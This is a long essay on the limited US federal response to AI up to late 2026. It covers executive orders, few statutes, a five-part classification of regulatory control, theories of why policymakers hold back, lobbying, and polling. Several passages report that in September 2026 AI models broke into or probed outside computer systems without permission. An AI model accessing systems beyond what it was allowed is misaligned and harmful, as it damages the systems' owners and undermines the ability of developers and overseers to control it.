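# The limited US government response to AI, and how far democratic channels can change AI's course

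## What the US government has done about AI, and what would count as changing its course

Federal policy on artificial intelligence in the United States consists of a few statutes, a larger number of presidential orders, and the rules that agencies make under older laws. As of December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules for them, while President Donald Trump has promised the industry that his administration will stay out of its way. Supporters and opponents of such rules work through the same institutions, so this section describes what those institutions have done so far and which of their actions could change how AI develops.

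### The federal record

Trump signed the first executive orders on AI in February 2019 and December 2020, during his first term. They dealt with research and the government's own use of AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it.

President Joe Biden went further in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists the order's main parts as reporting requirements for advanced models, guidance on watermarking (marking AI-made content to make it recognizable), and initiatives on privacy, civil rights and the workforce. Only the reporting requirements applied directly to frontier developers. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not restrict what they could train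 or release.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which required agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. It also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, together with three orders on data centers, exports and government purchasing. Its web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a national race for "global dominance" in AI and divides the plan into innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. That November another order launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI.

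Congress has passed one statute aimed directly at a harm that AI causes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives online platforms 48 hours after a notice to remove them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It covers both real photographs and deepfakes, which are images made or altered with AI. Stanford HAI adds that victims can sue for damages under the act, but this is doubtful because Steptoe lists that right in a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and which had gone no further by August. The duties in TAKE IT DOWN fall on people who post images and platforms that host them, so a company has no new duty under the act just for training an image model.

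Most of the government's other actions have come from the president. After the Senate refused in July 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He signed another order, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that commits their companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

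In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the November midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and with it subpoena power, starting January 3, 2027.

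### Bills against laws

Members of the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027, had introduced 145 AI bills by about February 2026 and passed one, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, a congressional news bulletin. That rate is no worse than the rate for bills overall. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki, in *Legislation of the 119th Congress*, counts 14,757 bills on all subjects over 16 months and 83 that the president signed, or about one in 178. This comparison weakens the case, often made by commentators, that such figures prove a special paralysis over AI. The AI rate means very little, since a second law would have doubled it, and both counts miss provisions that sponsors fold into larger bills.

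State legislatures pass a much larger share of the bills they consider. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker of state bills, lists 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 145, or 12%. (The number 145 also appears in the federal count by coincidence.) Stanford HAI uses a narrower filter, counting only laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence", and finds 150, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

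Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related federal laws in the United States from 2016 to 2025, the most of any country in the G20 group of large economies. South Korea is second with 17. The US total is higher than the "one law out of 145 bills" figure because it spans ten years and includes any statute with AI provisions, even large omnibus laws. Much of the earlier legislation concerns the government's own work. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law as part of the defense bill at the start of 2021, set up coordination of federal AI research, and a 2022 act provided AI training for officials who buy technology. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones, and none of the 25 US laws is comparable to South Korea's framework act, which covers AI as a whole.

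Washington has passed few laws on AI, but it has not ignored the subject. Congressional hearings on AI heard from 5 witnesses in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. By Stanford HAI's count, federal bodies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. That count includes executive orders, among them "Removing Barriers", and 28 of the 58 regulations came from the Executive Office of the President. The count therefore measures how active officials were, and their activity in 2025 included removing rules as well as making them.

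The government also pays for AI. Between 2013 and 2024 it put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants. Private investors in the United States put in about fourteen times as much, $285.9 billion, in 2025 alone. Even less government money goes to checking the technology. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package, then before Congress, with up to $10 million for CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests advanced AI models (renamed CAISSI later in 2026).

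### Who can make binding rules

Congress has the widest power. A statute can bind any company in the country, create an agency, fund it, or override state law (preemption). But to pass one, both chambers have to approve the same text, the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to vote to end debate (cloture), and the president has to sign the bill unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The president can act in a day, but an executive order directs the government, and it can bind a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. Biden's reporting requirements, for example, rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

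Federal agencies write and enforce detailed regulations within the limits of the statutes that empower them, which can be old and broad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in October 2026 it used that authority, without an AI-specific law, to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The same authority can also be used to discourage safeguards against discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) summarizes a proposed policy statement in which the FTC warned that companies that build chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs might be breaking the ban on deception. The FTC also suggested that obeying Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law could expose a company to federal liability.

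States can legislate on nearly anything that federal law has not preempted, and a large state's rule often governs a product nationwide because companies dislike making two versions. Counties and towns have the powers their state grants them, which for AI mostly means zoning and permits for data centers. When someone sues, a judge can award damages, order a company to stop doing something, or strike down a rule made by any of the other bodies, and a higher court's reasoning then binds the courts below it. Court orders can restrict a company's core work. Florida, for instance, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

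### Five kinds of control

Many rules about AI could pass without changing its course. "Course" here means both pace (how quickly developers produce more capable models) and direction (what they build those models to do, and with what safeguards). Judging any route open to citizens and officials requires asking what a rule acts on, and five kinds of control cover most of the possibilities.

A disclosure rule makes developers publish or report information. For example, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

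A conduct rule, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, governs how companies or people design, sell or use AI, and is enforced through penalties or damages.

A release rule sets a condition, such as passing a test, that a model must meet before its developer may release it. No such federal rule exists, but a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction until Congress passed a law requiring the government to review and approve AI products before release.

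A development limit slows, pauses or forbids building certain models, whether or not anyone plans to release them. Sanders has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect this or two other Senate proposals to advance.

An input limit restricts the electricity, land, or compute that AI development needs. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run models. Federal controls on exporting advanced chips to China are an example of an input limit.

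A developer can obey every disclosure and conduct rule and still train its next model on the planned date, so both kinds of rule can fully succeed by their own standards without changing the pace or direction of AI development. Disclosure rules require the company to write and publish its safety protocol and report incidents, but no official decides whether the protocol is good enough for training to go ahead. TAKE IT DOWN, a conduct rule, requires platforms to delete an abusive image within 48 hours. This helps the person in the picture, but it doesn't take the model that produced the image out of service or delay its successor.

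There are two complications. First, disclosure can have indirect effects, through the people who read what a company discloses. In September 2026, after the reports of models breaching outside systems, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then announced that it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to tell how far the disclosures caused this, because in the same few weeks an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In any case, OpenAI acted voluntarily and could reverse its decision. Second, conduct rules can affect whether a model is released. If courts made developers pay enough for the harm their models do, a developer might hold a model back until it was safer, and the conduct rule would then have much the same effect as a release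 rule.

The other complication is that a more forceful kind of rule can still be weak. A release test that every model passes delays nothing. Restricted chips still get through if nobody enforces the controls. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried out a crackdown on suspected chip smuggling that Trump had approved three times that year, and that a Chinese university with deep military ties had bought restricted Nvidia chips through a local supplier. The kind of control shows where a rule could have an effect, but whether it does depends on the threshold, the penalty and the enforcement.

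People who want looser rules can use the same test. Repealing a disclosure rule saves a company some paperwork but does not by itself speed up the next model. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the reporting duty lapsed, but this freed no stalled training runs because the duty had never given officials the power to stop one. Faster permits for data centers do meet the test, because they affect an input to AI development. A federal law that preempted a state's rule on model releases would also meet it, if a state had one.

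The main federal measures, placed on this scale, look like this:

| Federal measure | Kind of control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirements in Biden's order (2023) | Disclosure rule | Revoked in January 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Conduct rule | In force |
| FTC powers over unfair or deceptive practices | Conduct rule | In use; investigation of AI companies under way |
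| Export controls on advanced chips | Input limit, on foreign buyers | In force, weakly enforced |
| "Diffusion" rule widening the chip controls (January 2025) | Input limit, on foreign buyers | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Order speeding up data center permits (July 2025) | Loosens input limits at home | In force |
| Order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Aims to remove state rules, chiefly on disclosure and conduct | In force |
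| Accord with AI companies (September 2026) | None; voluntary audits and controls | Signed |

The table contains no release rule and no development limit. The June 2026 order seems not to have added either, since Lau and colleagues still describe the White House's approach that autumn as "a voluntary program of self-policing". The only federal input limits restrain foreign buyers, while presidents of both parties have tried to expand inputs at home. In his last week in office, for example, Biden ordered the government to fast-track frontier data centers on federal land. Federal rules have thus put some limits on what people may do with AI, but the government's main influence on how fast American companies build it has been to help them.

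### Failure or choice

People who call this response "limited" may mean that the government failed to act, or that it decided not to. The first reading is common among those who want safety rules. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September 2026 recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, a demand that assumes Congress is neglecting its job. The legislative calendar gives this view some support. The White House itself sent Congress a blueprint for AI legislation in March 2026, but by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

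The second reading fits the executive branch far better than the first. The Trump administration was carrying out a policy when it revoked its predecessor's order on its first day in office, titled the replacement "Removing Barriers" and sent lawyers to challenge state laws. Trump stated that policy outright in September 2026, when he pledged that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Someone who thinks early regulation would make the country lose its lead, or keep a young technology from developing, can see the same record as restraint working as intended.

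Congress is harder to classify. Some of its inaction was deliberate, as when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September. But the Senate had also voted 99–1 in 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI, which suggests it had not settled on leaving AI alone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave two explanations for the inaction, a lack of consensus among lawmakers and a president opposed to regulation.

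After the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it will be easier to tell whether the failure to bring bills to a vote or the president's decision mattered more. New majorities can bring stalled bills to a vote, but they have less power over a president's decision. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), while overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes.

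## Why federal policymakers have held back

On September 24, 2026, the day he received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him as arguing for unfettered development, so he wanted to leave the law as it was, not to stop developers.

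Many people in Washington share that conclusion and have more careful reasons for it. Others suspect that those reasons hide the influence of the industry's money. The motive matters to anyone trying to change or keep the policy. Good evidence might persuade an official who sincerely thinks new rules would do more harm than good, but it probably won't persuade one who is protecting donors. That official would have to fear losing something else, such as an election, before changing position.

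### The case for restraint

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has probably argued for regulatory restraint at greater length than anyone else. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he proposed that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it will do serious harm. He thinks that regulators who plan around worst cases also prevent the best outcomes, and that nobody protests the loss of a medicine or company that never existed. In 2024 he called for a "learning period moratorium", during which governments would hold off on new AI rules while they learned how the technology behaved.

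One concern is that early rules will target the wrong thing, as some already have. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft sorted systems by their purpose, such as screening job applicants, and barely dealt with general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and European legislators had to write new provisions for the models behind it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Within about a year, developers were getting large improvements by letting models compute for longer while answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

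Supporters of restraint also argue that the law already covers most of what people fear from AI. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, an employer may not discriminate by algorithm, and a company that sells a defective product can owe damages. Members of both parties have made this argument. In April 2023, the heads of four federal agencies under Biden jointly declared that their existing powers applied to automated systems. In December 2024, a House task force of 24 members from both parties advised Congress to check whether an AI problem was really new before legislating, and to proceed incrementally. Trump made a similar argument in a post: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

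Existing law works for fraud but less well for discrimination. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which don't require proof that the discrimination was intentional and are therefore best suited to challenging biased software. Existing law is weakest for the break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed in September 2026. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access intentionally, and a developer whose model broke in unprompted may not have intended it. Existing law also mostly applies after the damage is done, which is tolerable for a bad loan but much less so for damage nobody can repair.

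Another argument against regulation is that it favors large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue, while startups can't. The usual evidence is the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% in the week after enforcement began. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising vendors. This is a good argument against rules that bind every business using AI, but a much weaker one against rules for frontier models, because companies without billions of dollars rarely build them and legislators can exempt small firms. California's SB 53, for example, applies its fuller requirements only to developers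 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Another reason for holding back is the concern that regulation would slow economic growth. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in the 119th Congress, often compares the United States with Europe. At a hearing in May 2025, he said that the two economies were similar in size in the early 1990s and that the American economy had since become about 50 percent larger. He credited much of this to the Clinton administration's light regulation of the internet. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Europe also differs in its energy, its capital markets and the number of languages a startup has to sell in, and Cruz himself gave part of the credit to the shale boom. He has proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years, if they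 explained how they would manage the risks.

Trump makes the same case on a larger scale. In September 2026 he predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Policymakers also worry about national strength, mainly about losing to China. Representative Jodey Arrington told a Texas audience the same month that the country should err on the side of innovation for this reason, though a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called the argument false (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*).

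Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a partly similar conclusion without the enthusiasm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and considered forecasts of catastrophe too uncertain to justify limits on who may build powerful models. They argued that such limits would be hard to enforce as knowledge spread and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They preferred resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with harm when it occurs. For example, they would put the main defense against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, in email filters and browsers rather than in the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud.

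The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favor still requires government action. They want the government to fund research on AI's risks, monitor failures and protect whistleblowers, which takes money or legislation. Better defenses would have made it harder for the models to break into computers in the September incidents. But the owners of those computers had no say in the risk the developers were running, and a policy of resilience leaves the owners to pay for the defenses.

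Supporters of restraint also disagree about how much they want. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the prospect of a veto could steer the next Congress toward light rules that deal with the core concerns. Even Trump has not ruled out regulation. He told reporters in Ireland on September 13 that "We can put guardrails", and later that month he signed an accord with AI companies stating that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

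### Does ignorance argue for waiting?

Thierer's proposal for a learning period depends on the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. People cite the dilemma both to oppose early rules and to demand them.

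Deciding whether to wait or regulate early requires more facts. Waiting is better if officials learn quickly, the technology stays easy to change in the meantime, and any harm during the wait can be repaired. Where these conditions fail, an imperfect early rule can be better than a well-informed late one.

For AI, the second condition looks doubtful. Tech firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and this investment is lifting both the economy and the stock market, according to Rugaber and colleagues. A rule that cut that investment would now reduce many people's savings. The government is also building AI into its own work, and its chatbot at America.gov may soon take passport applications. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a valuation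 above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once pension funds hold those shares, even more people will have a reason to resist a limit on AI development.

The best reply in favor of waiting is that laws become entrenched too. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 gives weaker protection to emails that a provider has stored for more than 180 days. That made some sense when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to change the rule, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the 180-day provision is still in the statute. If Congress can't fix a rule that no House member voted to keep, it is reasonable to be cautious about writing new ones.

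Collingridge thought that decision makers should expect to be wrong, and should therefore prefer choices they can correct quickly and easily. A disclosure rule with an expiry date fits this advice well, since it produces information and lapses unless renewed. A detailed permanent code fits it poorly, as does a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would stop states from experimenting and require another act of Congress to undo. A temporary limit on AI development is harder to judge, because officials can lift it but companies may not recover the lost time.

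The dilemma least supports waiting without trying to learn more about AI. People who oppose rules because AI is poorly understood should want the government to study it, but funding for that has been small. A spending package in early 2026 included up to $10 million for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. By comparison, three AI companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in a single quarter of that year.

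### Who gains from a rule, and who pays

Political scientists have an explanation for inaction that does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. The economist Mancur Olson set it out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a policy is worth V to a group, one member receives a fraction F of that value, and securing the policy costs that member C. Acting alone, the member gains only if F × V is greater than C.

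Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in total. Any one of them could spend $10 million on stopping the rule and come out far ahead. Suppose the rule would also save 340 million Americans $10 each. The public would gain $3.4 billion, much more than the companies would lose, but a citizen who spent $100 worth of time and travel on the campaign would lose more than they gained. They would also get the $10 without campaigning if other people did the work. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes organize easily and that large groups usually don't, even when they have more to gain in total.

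This still applies when people believe that AI could kill them, a stake far larger than $10, because one person's phone call almost never decides the outcome. A large V leads people to act only if they also think their effort will make a difference, or if they get something else out of taking part, such as company or a sense of duty.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought Olson's account too gloomy, because Congress had in fact passed many laws that burdened a few companies for the benefit of the public. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many:

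| Wilson's name for it | Who gains | Who pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Nearly everyone | Tax breaks for AI developers |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Nearly everyone | A few | Safety tests before a frontier model's release |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | Payments to publishers for training data |
| Majoritarian politics | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Taxpayer-funded AI lessons in schools |

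Safety rules for frontier models are an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He found that such laws pass when someone turns a scattered concern into a public cause, often with the help of a scandal. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety. He published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, the press revealed that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

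The federal record on AI fits this scheme fairly well. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects people who can tell Congress exactly what happened to them, and it cost the big platforms so little that Meta and Snap endorsed it. In September 2026, with warnings of catastrophe in the news, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs that AI adds for consumers. Voters see those costs in their bills every month.

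### What lobbying money buys

AI companies are spending more on lobbying in Washington. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

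Most of the growth in lobbying spending came from the newer companies. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, nearly triple its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double. Google, at about $6.5 million, and Microsoft, at about $5 million, spent about as much as usual. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of the year.

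These numbers are rough. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that the two AI developers together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But the growth rate from Project On Government Oversight implies that all three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter. Nvidia's share would then be about $2.9 million, almost certainly more than Anthropic's. The two counts presumably treat some payments differently. Federal lobbying reports also don't break down quarterly spending by subject, so Meta's $5.9 million includes whatever it spent on child safety or antitrust.

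The money also doesn't all push in one direction. Some AI companies favor more oversight, according to a Project On Government Oversight article, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, goes too far when he says in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) is more misleading, because its total of over $180 million from the industry to super PACs and similar election groups combines donors who want opposite things.

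The best evidence on whether lobbying works comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They randomly sampled 98 issues on which organizations were lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues over four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of the issues, but when it did change, it tended to change a lot.

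Lobbying groups' money was a poor predictor of which side won, partly because rich and poor groups often shared a side and well-funded sides commonly faced each other. Defending existing policy was a better predictor of winning. Defenders only had to raise doubts or keep a proposal off a crowded agenda, while challengers had to win attention and then get their proposal through every stage of lawmaking.

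Money may still matter. Baumgartner and colleagues sampled issues that already had lobbyists, so their study would miss problems that never reached Washington because nobody could pay to bring them there. They also thought that existing policy reflected advantages wealthy interests had won in earlier fights, and a study of later changes would not capture that influence.

Opponents of federal AI safety rules therefore start with an advantage they didn't have to buy. Companies seeking a federal ban on state AI laws start at a disadvantage, because they are the ones trying to change existing policy. Despite the industry's resources, the Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. The absence of both a federal safety law and a federal ban on state laws is what one would expect from Baumgartner's findings.

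### Who understands the technology

Lobbyists also supply knowledge. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly work by giving research, draft text and political advice to legislators who already agree with them, rather than by buying votes or changing minds. This help lets those legislators do more. On this account, an AI company can influence Congress without persuading any opponents, because its allies are better prepared.

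Congress has made itself more dependent on such help. Its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, wrote about 750 studies for committees. It had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year by the end. The new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995 and cut House committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019, but most members still rely on a few young staffers who each handle many subjects.

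When AI becomes urgent, legislators tend to call in the companies. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, opened his series of closed AI forums in September 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and other technology firms, alongside labor and civil rights leaders. Three years later, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Speaker Mike Johnson wanted industry leaders in "one big meeting" to "work this out together" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Trump planned to consult the industry before naming who would oversee his accord with the companies.

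It is sensible for officials to ask companies about their models, since companies know things about them that nobody else does, but officials hear only what executives choose to pass on. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even a better-staffed Congress would not have known about those warnings unless it had the power to demand them and someone who knew to ask.

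Lack of technical expertise is a weak explanation on its own for Congress's inaction on AI. State legislatures generally have fewer technical staff than Congress, yet they have enacted far more AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, but the bipartisan draft bill he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, still met opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some Democrats hope that a new generation will do better. Amanda Litman, whose group Run for Something recruits progressive candidates, told Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* that people who understand technology can legislate on it better. That may be true, but lack of knowledge probably affects the quality of laws, and who drafts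 them, more than whether Congress passes any.

### Telling principle from influence

An official who believes in restraint and one who is serving the industry will usually vote the same way, so their motives are easier to tell apart in cases where they would act differently. In one such case, in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If the administration did whatever the leading companies asked, it should have moved toward rules. Trump instead wondered why industry leaders were calling for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*). His response is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI developers dictate federal policy.

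This doesn't rule out outside influence on officials, though. The companies that wanted to slow down were not the whole industry, and chipmakers and investors earn more when developers go faster. Officials may also have been protecting the stock market rather than following any company's wishes. Companies also don't always want the regulation they publicly request. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing agency for powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors, so an official who turns down such a request may be acting on principle. A better test of influence would be a specific bill that some large developers endorse and others oppose, and on which officials had to take a side.

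David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, wrote in reply to the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it, Superville and Tang reported. But each company has reason to fear losing customers and staff if it slows down and its rivals don't, and an agreement among competitors to hold back a product could break antitrust law. An official who sincerely preferred a voluntary slowdown would therefore support an antitrust exemption for one. Opposition to both the rule and the exemption would be a sign that the official doesn't want any slowdown.

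Political conviction explains some federal actions on AI better than restraint or lobbying does. Trump's July 2025 order on purchasing required the models that agencies buy to be free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and the FTC's proposed 2026 policy statement warned companies about designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs. Someone who thinks the government should not tell developers how to design their models ought to object whichever party does it, so these actions fit poorly with a general principle of leaving AI alone. They don't look like favors to the industry either.

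It would also help if officials stated in advance what would change their minds, because anyone waiting for better evidence has to be able to recognize it. Johnson conceded after the September warnings that AI needed "some guardrails", while Trump compared the safety concerns to the hoaxes he says his opponents invented against him. Advocates of strict rules should also be able to name the results that would persuade them to loosen one.

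Trump's beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because federal restraint predates his second term. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022 and passed no comprehensive AI law. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, so few members would have seen the need for one. But a Democratic Senate still passed none in 2023 and 2024, when members did see the need. Lobbying, the advantages of existing policy and the difficulty of agreeing on a text will explain federal restraint better than any Republican theory of innovation if the new Democratic majorities also fail to send Trump a bill on frontier models.

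## Turning public opinion into political pressure

The new Democratic majorities are more likely to send Trump a bill on frontier models if members expect their voters to reward it. A very large majority of Americans want safety rules for AI, but far fewer seem likely to change their vote to get them, so a legislator can disappoint that majority and still be re-elected.

### What Americans say about AI

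The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) between September 24 and 27, 2026, while the break-ins by AI models were still in the news. Of those adults, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who called it very important. Respondents also distrusted the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% had little or no trust. While 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

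The 91% figure is less informative than it looks because "guardrails" is a vague term. Trump used the word that same week for the Justice Department's existing powers, so someone who agreed with him that no new law was needed could still have answered yes. Quinnipiac asked more specifically about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, and 86% were in favor.

Majorities are smaller on questions about AI's pace and the amount of regulation. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in early October that 66% wanted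 more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Gallup survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

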